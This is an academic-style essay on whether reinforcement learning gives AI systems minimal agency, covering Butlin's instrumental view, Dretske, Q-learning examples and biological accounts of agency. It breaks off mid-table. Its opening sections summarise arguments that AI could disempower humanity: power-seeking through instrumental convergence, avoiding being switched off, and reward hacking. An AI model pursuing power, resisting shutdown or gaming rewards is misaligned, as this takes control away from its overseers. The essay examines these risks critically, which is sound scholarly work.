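# Whether reinforcement learning gives trained systems genuine minimal agency

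## What minimal agency is and why arguments about AI risk depend on it

Minimal agency is the least a system needs to count as acting for goals. It does not require consciousness, reflection or moral responsibility. Philosophers have long disputed which animals, plants and machines have it, and the dispute now includes AI systems. For these, the answer may depend on how the system learned its behavior.

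In reinforcement learning, a system's own outputs receive numerical rewards, and training makes the outputs that lead to more reward more likely. In imitation training, engineers adjust a system towards outputs supplied as correct, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a human text. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, the standard form of imitation training, does not.

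Whether AI systems have goals matters outside philosophy. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper whose contributors include the philosopher Peter Railton, describes agency as a source of abilities that passive AI systems lack, and of great promise and great risk. The gravest risk is that AI systems might take control of the future away from human beings. Arguments that this could happen rest on an agency premise, the assumption that advanced AI systems will have goals and act to achieve them. If reinforcement learning gives systems goals, its already wide use by AI companies supports this premise; otherwise, the premise needs other support.

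### Where the risk arguments assume goals

Leonard Dung (2025) sets out one such argument in five premises in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He defines disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. This includes extinction, but also a position like that of chimpanzees today, whose living conditions depend on human goals.

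1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that can permanently disempower it. Dung points to the gains that language models have made as engineers enlarged them, and to a projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computation available for training the largest models will grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100.
2. If humanity can build such AI, it will. Profit and military rivalry push that way, and as computing gets cheaper, more states, companies and eventually private citizens will be able to do it.
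3. If humanity builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want. Designers must specify the right goals and also make the system keep to them in situations unlike its training. With a system this powerful they may get only one attempt.
4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity, because power helps with almost any goal.
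5. If it tries, it will succeed.

The argument is deductively valid, and Dung suggests treating the probability that all five premises are true as the lowest probability one should give the conclusion.

Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity if it would succeed if it tried. This definition makes the fifth premise almost a tautology, as he admits, and it means that the first premise is already about a system that can try, and so can have goals. The fourth premise depends most on goals. Dung bases it on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which says that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, an AI whose only final goal was to maximise the number of paperclips would make more of them if nobody could switch it off. Dung expects such a system to seek power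 once it believes that it can get power, that power would be useful, and that seeking it would have few downsides. None of this reasoning applies to a system with no final goal. Dung also mentions that people might build a power-seeking AI on purpose, from malice or carelessness, but that AI would also have to try to gain power.

In a footnote, Dung answers the objection that current AI systems are not agents. He thinks they differ from full agents only in degree. Some systems already reward hack, meaning they score well in ways their designers did not intend, and he thinks such behaviour could lead to disempowerment if the system were powerful enough. He adds that agency may grow along with planning and reasoning, and that companies have reasons to build agents deliberately.

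Dung considers whether an AI's motives might be too messy for a single-minded pursuit of power. Human motives often are, because people have many drives and some of them get in the way of domination. Dung replies that current methods seem to produce motives with a cleaner structure. In standard reinforcement learning, he writes, the reward function seems to determine the model's final goal, and the model learns to seek whatever serves it. He is right to hedge this claim, because it is an open question whether training on a reward gives a system that reward as its goal, or any goal.

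*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes agency an explicit condition of its argument. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked through six premises about the period to 2070 and put the probability of catastrophe at about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. His argument concerns only systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking; they understand what gaining power over people would do for them; and they engage in "agentic planning", which means that they have objectives, use a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and carry out those plans. His main example of such planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.

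The condition is looser than it sounds. A planner in Carlsmith's sense does not need an explicit formula for its objectives, and those objectives can be short-lived. It does not have to keep learning after training, and it may do nothing except answer questions. Carlsmith does not require any particular inner mechanism, only one close enough to choosing outputs for their predicted outcomes that one can forecast the system's behaviour by assuming it chooses that way. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, meets the condition, but thermostats, forest fires and robots that twitch at random do not. Carlsmith leaves open whether the language model GPT-3 meets it, since its text may not show whether anything like planning produced it. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request fails the condition if it does not choose its words to promote an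 objective of its own.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that the world will not need agentic planning systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require agentic planning, and perhaps most valuable work doesn't either. But he notes that planning is useful, that it may arise as a by-product of sophistication, and that building planners may be the most efficient way to do valuable work with available techniques. Reinforcement learning would be one such technique if it produced goals whether or not anyone asked for them. Carlsmith says that confusion about concepts like agency is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

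Other writers depend on the premise too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, give as one reason to doubt that AI can be kept aligned that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Even if the premise is true, it does not show that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. He remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also notes, without pursuing the point, that many of these arguments treat AI systems as having and optimising goals, and that it may not be obvious that they do.

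### A glacier, a heart and an agent

On Butlin's account of minimal agency, an agent pursues goals and does well or badly by the standard of those goals. A heart can also do well or badly, because it has the function of pumping blood, but it has no goal and is not an agent. A glacier interacts with its surroundings, but it isn't supposed to do anything, so it can neither succeed nor fail.

On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, the heart's standard comes from its history. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood and the animals that had them left offspring. Butlin thinks goals also come from history, but from a more particular kind. On his instrumental view, an agent is a system whose learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and reward. A goal in this sense belongs to the whole system that deals with its environment over time, whereas a function can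 belong to a part, such as an organ or a group of connections in a neural network.

Butlin does not treat planning, cooperation, emotion or reflection on one's motives as essential to agency, although philosophers of agency usually study them in humans. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, likewise defines agency without reference to consciousness. He argues that consciousness is hard to detect, and that if agency depended on it, identifying agents would be equally hard. He also wants the concept of agency to explain differences between systems that theories of consciousness do not capture. Moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons, is a separate and more demanding capacity. A chess program, for example, can pursue the opponent's queen without feeling anything or deserving blame.

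Such a minimal notion of agency can't support the risk arguments alone. Butlin says that his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, and a system could qualify under it while still being far from making plans about the world. Carlsmith asks only whether a system behaves as a planner would, whatever its history. A system might therefore meet his condition without the kind of learning that Butlin requires, and failing Butlin's definition would not make it any safer.

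### Learning from a score and learning from a model answer

A guest who wants coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen could learn to make it by copying the host, who corrects each movement as it happens. This is imitation training, in which every situation comes with a right answer and the learner moves towards it. Left alone, the guest could instead experiment and judge the finished coffee. The only feedback is then that judgment, which is the reward, and the guest must work out which of the earlier steps deserve the credit.

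The guest's policy is the rule for what to do next, given what is on the counter. An episode is one attempt, from entering the kitchen to drinking the coffee. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses coffee to distinguish reward from value. Drinking it is worthwhile in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, so a learner that went only by immediate reward would never do it. But grinding has value because, as part of the right routine, it leads to drinking the coffee.

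In an AI system, the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into outputs. Engineers choose the reward, which Haas describes as a way for researchers to communicate what they want the system to achieve. The goal of training is to maximize the total reward over an episode, which may be a game or a single answer to a mathematics problem.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

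### The word "agent"

Textbooks on reinforcement learning call the learner an agent from the first page. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook Haas follows, also propose that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected total reward. A student who takes this vocabulary at face value assumes that the learner is an agent without examining whether it is one.

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Alex Turner (2023) objects to calling systems agents just because they were trained with reinforcement learning. Throughout his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, he accepted that this training creates agents and that supervised learning does not, but he later found no good reason for that belief. Researchers were already using the word in 1995, before deep learning, so the usage cannot reflect any discovery about what happens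 inside large trained networks. He compares this to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before investigating. He recommends saying "policy" until someone has found out how the policy works, for instance that it searches ahead for ways to reach a goal it represents internally.

Turner finds a little evidence that reinforcement learning produces agency. Engineers use it for robots and video games, tasks that seem to call for action. It can also strengthen behaviour that no human could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, and the system's present behaviour often shapes the data on which it trains next. He considers all three points weak evidence. He gives some weight to the fact that human and animal brains seem to use something like reinforcement learning, since humans are at least sometimes agents. On balance, he leans towards the view that reinforcement learning organises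 abilities that a network already has into the pursuit of goals. But he does not think it much more dangerous than other ways of adjusting a network, and he warns that a model trained only to predict text could seek power too.

One reader replied in a review beneath the post that Turner had a valid point but took it too far. If an agent is something that learns about its environment, makes plans and carries them out, then the whole learning process, including training, is a fairly good candidate. The trained policy is a weaker candidate, because it may become useless in an environment that wasn't part of its training.

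Butlin set out to defend the textbook usage, but he and Turner disagree less than this suggests because they ask different questions. Turner asks what a trained network computes, while Butlin asks what kind of learning shaped its outputs, so both could be right about the same program. Turner's question matters more for the agency premise because the danger lies in what a system goes on to do. Butlin's account bears on that danger only if the kind of learning he describes tends to produce systems that keep pursuing goals.

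### Five dimensions of agency

Dung doubts that a single line between agents and non-agents can serve every purpose people have for the concept of agency. He proposes five dimensions of agency, so one system may have more agency than another in some respects and less in others.

| Dimension | What it measures | Dung's minimal example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | How far a system seeks certain states and maintains them against disturbance | A chess program |
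| Autonomy | How far it starts its own activity and relies on what it has learned | A game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning |
| Efficacy | How far it changes the world without a person as go-between | A goal-directed robot |
| Planning | How far ahead it makes connected decisions in service of a goal | A system trained by reinforcement learning |
| Intentionality | How far it acts for reasons that it can examine and endorse or reject | Humans, perhaps intelligent animals |

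Dung treats goal-directedness as necessary for agency. He takes a generous test for its minimal form from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. A pocket calculator fails this test because it does not keep seeking out any state.

Dung thinks every dimension except intentionality clearly matters to the danger AI might pose. Reflecting on its own goals could make a system less predictable, but it could also make the system less inclined to grab power. The dimensions also differ in what can change them. A language model that only returns text to a person has little efficacy, but engineers can raise its efficacy without further training by connecting it to a web browser or a robot arm. A few lines of ordinary software can also prompt the model repeatedly, so that it no longer needs a user to prompt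 it. The case for a special link between reinforcement learning and the agency premise therefore has to rest mainly on goal-directedness and planning.

It also has to rest on a comparison. Reinforcement learning strengthens the agency premise only if goal pursuit is more likely given that training than given imitation training alone. If G stands for a system's pursuing goals, the condition is

P(G | reinforcement learning) > P(G | imitation training alone).

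A wider gap gives stronger support. Showing that a system trained by reinforcement learning pursues goals would not establish the inequality, because a system trained by imitation might pursue them just as readily. Defining agency in terms of reinforcement learning, or something close to it, would not establish it either, since a definition can put the two systems in different classes without giving any reason to expect them to behave differently. G has to be something either system could turn out to do, such as choosing outputs for their consequences and finding another route when the usual one is blocked. The comparison must also hold other things equal, because a larger network may plan better than a smaller one whatever its training. In his version of the question, Turner therefore fixes the network design and asks which kinds of learning are more likely to make the network plan.

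## An image classifier and an Atari player

Butlin bases his account of minimal agency on that of the philosopher Fred Dretske. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and several articles, Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only something that has learned can act in this sense. By "thought" he meant something so simple that a bird could easily have it.

Take a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a pellet and eats it, and the pellet tastes good. After more such meals, the visual state comes to trigger pecking. For Dretske, an output of some type B is an action if an internal state causes it through a connection that learning has formed, and three conditions hold:

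1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. This learning happens partly because R-states correlate with E.

In the bird, R is the visual state, E is the presence of red pellets, and B is pecking and eating. The third condition matters most. If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would have brought food no more often than pecking at any other time, and the habit would not have formed. The link between the state and the pellets therefore helps explain why the bird now pecks. Dretske concludes that the state represents red pellets. He is also willing to say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it and pecks because it thinks so.

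### A classifier that meets the conditions

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2012, and it was one of the breakthroughs of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. During training, the network receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. The training program then supplies the correct label and works backwards through the network to find how each connection should change to make that label more probable. It changes the connections slightly and goes on to the next picture.

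Textbooks describe an unknown function f that takes each picture x to its correct label, and a training set of pairs (x, f(x)). The network computes a function h, and training brings h closer to f. The order of the pairs does not matter, and the network's outputs do not affect which picture comes next.

Butlin checks AlexNet against Dretske's three conditions, with pictures of pandas as the example. After some training, a certain pattern of activity inside the network (R) correlates with pictures of pandas (E). The network has learned to give the category "panda" a high probability (B) when this pattern occurs. It learned to do so because of the correlation. The pattern mostly occurred when the correct label was "panda", so training tended to preserve the connections from the pattern to that label. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, and on Dretske's theory it acts whenever it labels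 a panda.

Dretske would have resisted this conclusion. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. AlexNet's designers chose its layout and training method, but they did not set the connections it uses to recognize pandas.

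Butlin concludes that Dretske's theory demands too little. AlexNet performs the function of classifying pictures, much as a heart performs the function of pumping blood, but it does not pursue a goal, and few people would naturally call it an agent. A follower of Dretske could reject this judgment about AlexNet and say that it is a very simple agent. Spam filters and translation tools would then be agents too, and calling a system an agent would tell us very little about whether it has goals that could conflict with ours.

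### How the Atari player learns

DQN (Deep Q-Network), a program that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, learned to play Atari video games at a human level. Its input is the pixels that a human player sees on the screen, and its outputs are the moves available to a human player, such as pressing the joystick button. Its reward comes from the game score. It learns each game separately and loses its ability to play one when it trains on another.

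DQN never receives the correct move, only the change in the score. A move may earn no points itself but still be the only way to reach the part of the game with the most points. DQN therefore estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following its policy. It picks the action with the highest estimate, except for some random moves for exploration.

The method for improving these estimates is Q-learning. After each action, the program computes a target:

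R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward that the action has just brought, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. The program then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

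The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that one update closes.

A two-state example shows what this does. In state 1, a short route gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A longer route gives no reward at first but leads to state 2, where an action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Let α be 0.5, γ be 0.9, and every estimate start at zero. If the learner takes the longer route three times, its estimates change as follows.

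| | Value of taking the longer route in state 1 | Value of the action in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After one trip | 0 | 5 |
| After two trips | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three trips | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first trip, the step out of state 1 earns no reward and leads to a state with an estimated value of zero, so the step's estimate stays at zero. The action in state 2 then earns a reward of 10, and its estimate rises halfway, to 5. On the second trip, the target for the step out of state 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate rises halfway, to 2.25. The short route can never be worth more than 1, so the longer one already has the higher estimate. With more trips, that estimate approaches 9, which is 0.9 × 10.

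If γ is 0, the target for the step out of state 1 is 0 + 0 × 5 = 0 on this and every later trip. The value of that step never rises, even if the learner takes the longer route a thousand times and receives 10 each time. The learner will end up preferring the action that gives a reward of 1.

A table can store the values of two states, but an Atari game has far too many screens for that. DQN therefore uses a neural network to estimate the values, and an update for one screen also changes the estimates for similar screens. A single update is rather like one of AlexNet's, because the network outputs a number and the program computes what the number should have been, then adjusts the connections. But AlexNet's target is a label fixed in advance, while DQN's depends on the score and the next screen, both of which depend on what DQN has just done.

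### The instrumental view

For Butlin, this sensitivity to where outputs lead is what makes DQN an agent. His instrumental view holds that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, and they do so because of a process that involves learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

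Meeting the two conditions separately is not enough. A program trained to imitate DQN's moves would have learned its outputs, and those outputs would help bring later reward, but Butlin argues that it would not be an agent, because its own training did not take the moves' consequences into account.

AlexNet fails because its outputs do not affect its later inputs, but it would still fail if they did. Suppose engineers mounted AlexNet on a camera that turned left whenever the network reported a panda, and kept training it with correct labels. Some wrong answers might now lead to easier pictures, but training would never strengthen them, since it compares each answer only with the label for the current picture. The learner with γ = 0 fails in the same way. It receives rewards, and its choice in state 1 decides whether it will ever see state 2, but it learns to value each choice only by the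 immediate reward.

A learner with a very small γ would behave the same way in this example as one with γ = 0. With γ = 0.05, the longer route is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is still less than 1, so the learner takes the short route. Yet unlike the learner with γ = 0, it meets Butlin's conditions. If the reward in state 2 were 100, the two would behave differently, because the longer route would be worth 5 to the learner with γ = 0.05 and still nothing to the other. Telling them apart may therefore require changing the environment and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

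Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, which does not pass value back one step at a time as Q-learning does. The learner completes many episodes under a fixed policy and records the total reward that follows each action in each state. It averages these totals, changes its policy to favour the actions with the highest averages, and repeats the process. In the two-state example, leaving aside the discount, it would record 10 for the longer route and 1 for the short one. It never stores the fact that the longer route passes through state 2, but Butlin thinks the method is sufficient because where an action leads still affects the total that follows, and the totals drive the learning.

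Butlin does not think that solving a multi-armed bandit problem is sufficient for agency. In this problem, the learner faces several slot machines, each of which pays out at random at its own rate, and has to find out which one pays best. Pulling a lever does not change the machines or the next choice. The learner therefore has no later state to steer towards, and Butlin says such systems are "not generally agents".

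Butlin also excludes planners that work from a ready-made model. If a programmer supplied a complete description of the two-state example, a planner could calculate that the long route is worth 9 and the short one 1, and would take the long route on its first attempt. It looks further ahead than DQN, but it has learned nothing, and Butlin says planners have little autonomy. A program that learned its model from experience would qualify.

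A definition that ignored history could reverse these verdicts. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) identifies agency with the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one took a given action. The planner does this. DQN estimates how much reward would follow each move but does not predict the next screen, so it is at best a doubtful case.

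Engineers often stop training once a system performs well enough and then run it with a fixed policy. Butlin still counts such a system as an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. A newly built DQN that moves at random is not yet an agent, but it gradually becomes one as learning explains more of what it does.

### How learning could create goals

None of this shows that a learner has goals rather than useful habits. Butlin's argument that it has goals starts from the historical view of the heart's function, which philosophers call the selected-effects theory.

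Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973, roughly, that such things do, and Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leaking gas hose. The gas poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose, so the leak persists because it poisons people, but that is not its function.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea avoids this problem by naming particular processes that create functions, such as natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of looking for one general rule. Both processes preserve features because of their effects, and build complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varied conditions. No such process produced the gas leak. Butlin extends the idea to artificial learning. He adds that every real learning method itself has a function, because evolution or a designer produced it, and he thinks this makes it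 more reasonable to apply standards of success to what the method produces.

He describes selection and learning with the same five elements: an entity whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. For AlexNet, the features are its connections and the feedback is the correct label. Training preserved the connections from the panda pattern to the "panda" output because they helped produce correct labels, so their function is to produce that label. If they produce "teapot" when the picture shows a panda, they malfunction.

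In Butlin's account, to have a goal, a system must receive feedback that includes the next input as well as a reward. It must also store information about which feedback follows which inputs, and use it to change itself in ways that make greater reward more likely in most environments. One can then explain an output by what outputs like it contribute to reward over a whole episode. This explanation applies to the whole system, because the whole system produces the sequence of outputs. On this account, DQN itself has a goal, in addition to the functions its connections have.

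A goal in this sense provides a standard for judging each action. In the two-state example, taking the short route earns a reward of 1, but it is a mistake because the learner could have earned 10.

The explanation of function is convincing, but getting from functions to goals takes a further argument. AlexNet as a whole has the function of classifying pictures, and DQN as a whole could equally be said to have the function of scoring points. Butlin says that only DQN has a goal, because only DQN's training shaped its outputs as parts of a sequence. The argument therefore depends heavily on the requirement of several steps.

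### Whether one step is enough

Bandit learners also select outputs by their consequences, since a payout is a consequence of pulling a lever. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of methods that learn as data arrive, describes bandit learning and reinforcement learning as closely related. Both look for a good policy and have to balance trying uncertain options against using those known to be good. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents demonstration software for reinforcement learning, says that agency enters the learning problem when the training data come to depend on the system's actions. A bandit learner meets this condition too, because it finds out what a lever pays only by pulling it.

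But if reward were enough for agency, a trivial change could make AlexNet an agent. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains how to turn a classification task into a reinforcement learning problem. The learner has one action for each category, and the environment gives a reward based on the original measure of error. This is a contextual bandit problem, because the learner sees a picture before each choice but its choice does not affect which picture comes next. A classifier trained this way could end up giving the same labels as AlexNet. Anyone who thinks that AlexNet has no goals should be reluctant to say that it would gain them if its trainers gave it scores instead of correct answers. This is a good reason not to count bandit learners as agents.

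However, the same reasoning may also rule out Dretske's bird as an agent. The bird sees a red pellet, eats it and tastes something good, and has no later stage to prepare for. Learning to do this is a contextual bandit problem. Butlin could reply that the bird's brain can also learn longer sequences, such as flying to a place with pellets and then eating them, and that it uses the same learning process in both cases. The bird would then still count as an agent, but eating a pellet would be an action partly because of what the bird could learn to do on other occasions.

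It is also unclear what counts as one step. Eating a pellet is one step if we treat it as a single output, but several if we separate pecking, picking up and swallowing. An engineer could also merge steps, turning the two-state example into a bandit problem by offering two levers, one for each complete route. The bandit learner would average the total reward from each route. A Monte Carlo learner would keep the same averages for its two actions in state 1 and make the same choice. Yet Butlin counts the Monte Carlo learner as an agent but not the bandit learner.

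Abel et al. (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency always depends on a chosen frame of reference. Their argument concerns properties that other researchers had proposed as essential to agency, not Butlin's conditions. But the two levers suggest that his conditions also depend on a frame, because someone has to decide where one output ends and the next begins.

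The two learners would differ if state 2 required a decision. Suppose that the reward of 10 is behind a left door half the time and a right door the other half, that the wrong door gives no reward, and that the learner can see which door is correct only when it reaches state 2. A bandit learner has to choose a complete route in advance, so if it takes the longer route it will average 5, whichever door it picks. A Monte Carlo learner can learn to use what it sees in state 2, and will then collect 10 every time. So learning over several steps, unlike one-step learning, allows a system to fit its later outputs to the situations that its earlier outputs have brought about. This is part of what people ordinarily mean by pursuing a goal, and it gives Butlin a better reason for his dividing line than the number of steps alone.

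Bandit learners do have one way to act for the sake of later reward, which is to explore. Suppose that lever A always pays 1, while lever B either always pays 0 or always pays 1.5, with equal probability. For a single pull, A is better, because B is worth only 0.75 on average. For ten pulls, it is better to try B first and switch to A if B pays nothing. That plan earns 15 half the time and 9 the other half, an average of 12, while pulling A every time earns 10. The first pull of B is a means to later reward because it gives the learner information, even though it does not change what either lever pays.

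In a simple bandit program, the engineers write the rule for when to explore. Butlin can exclude the program because it does not learn to explore from the rewards it receives. But engineers could treat the ten pulls as one episode, feed the result of each pull back to the system as an input, and reward it for the total. Over thousands of such games, a system could learn to try B first, and it would then meet his conditions. His phrase "not generally" allows for this case.

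Bandit learners therefore lack something real, but the lack is a matter of degree, because a system may be able to adapt at one point in an episode or at a thousand. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, assumes that there is a range of forms of agency, which fits these cases better than a single boundary does. A range also fits the arguments about AI risk better. A bandit learner that chose among complete trading strategies could do great damage with a single choice. But to take power from people who resist, a system would have to respond to what they did, and a learner that only makes isolated choices has had no training in that.

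### Learning, evolution and design

Butlin takes the requirement of learning from Dretske. According to Butlin, Dennett objected to this requirement in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), arguing that it is unclear why learning, rather than evolution or a designer, has to connect the environment, the internal state and the behaviour. A chick might hatch with its visual system already connected to pecking, because ancestors with that connection ate better and left more offspring. From its first day it would behave just like the bird that had to learn.

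One reply is that without the requirement, too many things would be agents. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and causes it to turn on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so it must have a state that correlates with the season. The idea that thought governs either of them is unappealing. But Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying, and it does not explain why learning should make the difference.

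His condition about instrumental value does not explain it either. A thermostat's output changes the temperature it registers next, and its designer chose the arrangement for that effect. If design could substitute for learning, the thermostat would plausibly meet the rest of the instrumental view.

Butlin suggests that the missing reason may be autonomy, in the sense used in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. An autonomous system has some independence from its designers' knowledge, or more generally from the information that went into its initial form. This gives learning a clear role, because DQN's designers did not need to know how to play a game well to build a program that could learn to. But Butlin says that a full justification would need more, and he grants Dretske the point for the purposes of his paper.

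Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, argue in more detail that learning matters. They follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in distinguishing dispositions, such as a vase's fragility, from abilities, such as playing chess. A vase is fragile because of its internal structure and does not have to do anything to become fragile. An ability takes practice, in which an agent attempts something, receives feedback and adjusts. They argue that reinforcement learning systems can have abilities in this sense, while systems built from logical rules have only dispositions like the vase's.

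Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that tinkering with a brain or programming a machine could in principle produce an ability without practice, and that a physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have the same skills. They reply that living creatures need continued practice to keep their abilities. A dog that nobody asks to sit will eventually stop responding to the command, and people lose languages they no longer speak. This is a good point about animals, but a DQN with fixed connections does not lose its abilities through disuse. Practice as they describe it also cannot explain what makes something an agent in the first place, because they define it as something agents do intentionally.

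Duplicates are a problem for Butlin as well. Philosophers sometimes imagine a "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Because the replica has no history of learning, Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. This is hard to believe, since the replica would climb out of the swamp and look for dry clothes, just as the original adult would.

Butlin says his claims are about particular running systems, not the algorithms they run. Software is routinely copied, though, so suppose an engineer copies a trained DQN's connections to a second computer. The second system has never been trained itself. It would be arbitrary to call the original an agent and the copy a non-agent, so Butlin should probably say that the copy inherits the history of the connections. But then the learning that makes a system an agent need not have happened to that system,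 and it becomes less clear why an animal could not inherit what evolution selected in its ancestors.

Evolution can also select behaviour for its later effects. A spider that spins a web by instinct gets no food from the spinning, but the web lets it catch food later, and spiders that spun good webs left more offspring. This resembles Monte Carlo control, where the total reward at the end determines which behaviour persists and nothing needs to represent the steps in between. Butlin introduces his proposal by saying that a goal requires a history "of learning or selection of a particular kind", although the instrumental view then requires learning. He could reply that a Monte Carlo learner stores a record of what followed each action in each state and uses it to change itself, while a population of spiders stores no such record. But this difference does not obviously show that the spider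 has no goal when it spins.

An account of agency could avoid these problems by ignoring a system's history and considering only how it produces an output, for instance whether it reasons about what to do. Butlin objects that this would put AlexNet and DQN in the same class, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Their outputs still differ, because AlexNet's are probabilities of labels and DQN's are estimates of future reward. But the numbers have these meanings largely because of how the networks were trained, so history still helps explain what a network is doing, even if it is not essential to agency.

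Dennett's objection succeeds against the claim that only learning can give a system goals. A planner given an accurate model would pursue reward at least as effectively as DQN, and the fact that it had never learned would not protect anyone it put at risk. Learning still matters to the agency premise, because training gave DQN a policy that its designers did not write and cannot simply read off from the network's connections. They supplied a score and a learning method, whereas the planner's programmer has to write down how the world works and what to aim for, and can read both afterwards.

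## Whether a bacterium has goals that a trained network lacks

A bacterium such as *E. coli* can find sugar without a map of its surroundings. It swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When they turn one way, the cell moves roughly straight ahead, and when they switch direction, it tumbles and faces a new direction. The cell tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so it travels further toward sugar than away from it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), point out that the bacterium has no access to its own position. It registers only a concentration that rises and falls as it swims.

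Barandiaran and colleagues treat the bacterium as a model case of agency. Butlin's instrumental view implies that it is not an agent if it inherited its way of swimming and did not learn it. The two accounts also disagree about DQN, the Atari player, which is an agent for Butlin but not by the standards of Barandiaran and colleagues. Butlin sets their account aside because it focuses on biology. But if goals depend on how a living thing maintains itself, rewarding a network for its outputs will not give it goals.

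### What the bacterium does that a gas does not

Barandiaran and colleagues found that most definitions of agency in robotics and AI relied on unexplained words such as "goal" and "action". They identified a common idea in these definitions, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They turned this idea into three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal agency.

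The first condition is individuality: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A bacterium's chemical reactions, by contrast, produce the parts of the cell, including the membrane that holds the reactions together. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's identity cannot depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent, whose identity would need another observer, and so on without end.

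The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the agent to be the source of what it does. This cannot simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Measuring which side influences the other more does not settle it either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it go through almost the same physical process on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

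dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the agent's state and E is the environment's. They have the same role in the first two equations, since each changes in response to both. Q is the set of conditions under which they interact, and p is some part of Q. In the third equation, the agent's state changes p during a period T. The diver's leg muscles do this when they push her off the rock, and gravity then pulls her down. The bacterium does it by changing how often its flagella reverse.

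The third condition, normativity, is that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A tremor in Parkinson's disease does not meet it either, because the tremor comes from the person's own body but serves none of her goals. In the bacterium, the standard comes from metabolism. The cell's parts constantly run down, and it must rebuild them from what it takes in, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks.

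Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases, and only the last meets all three.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
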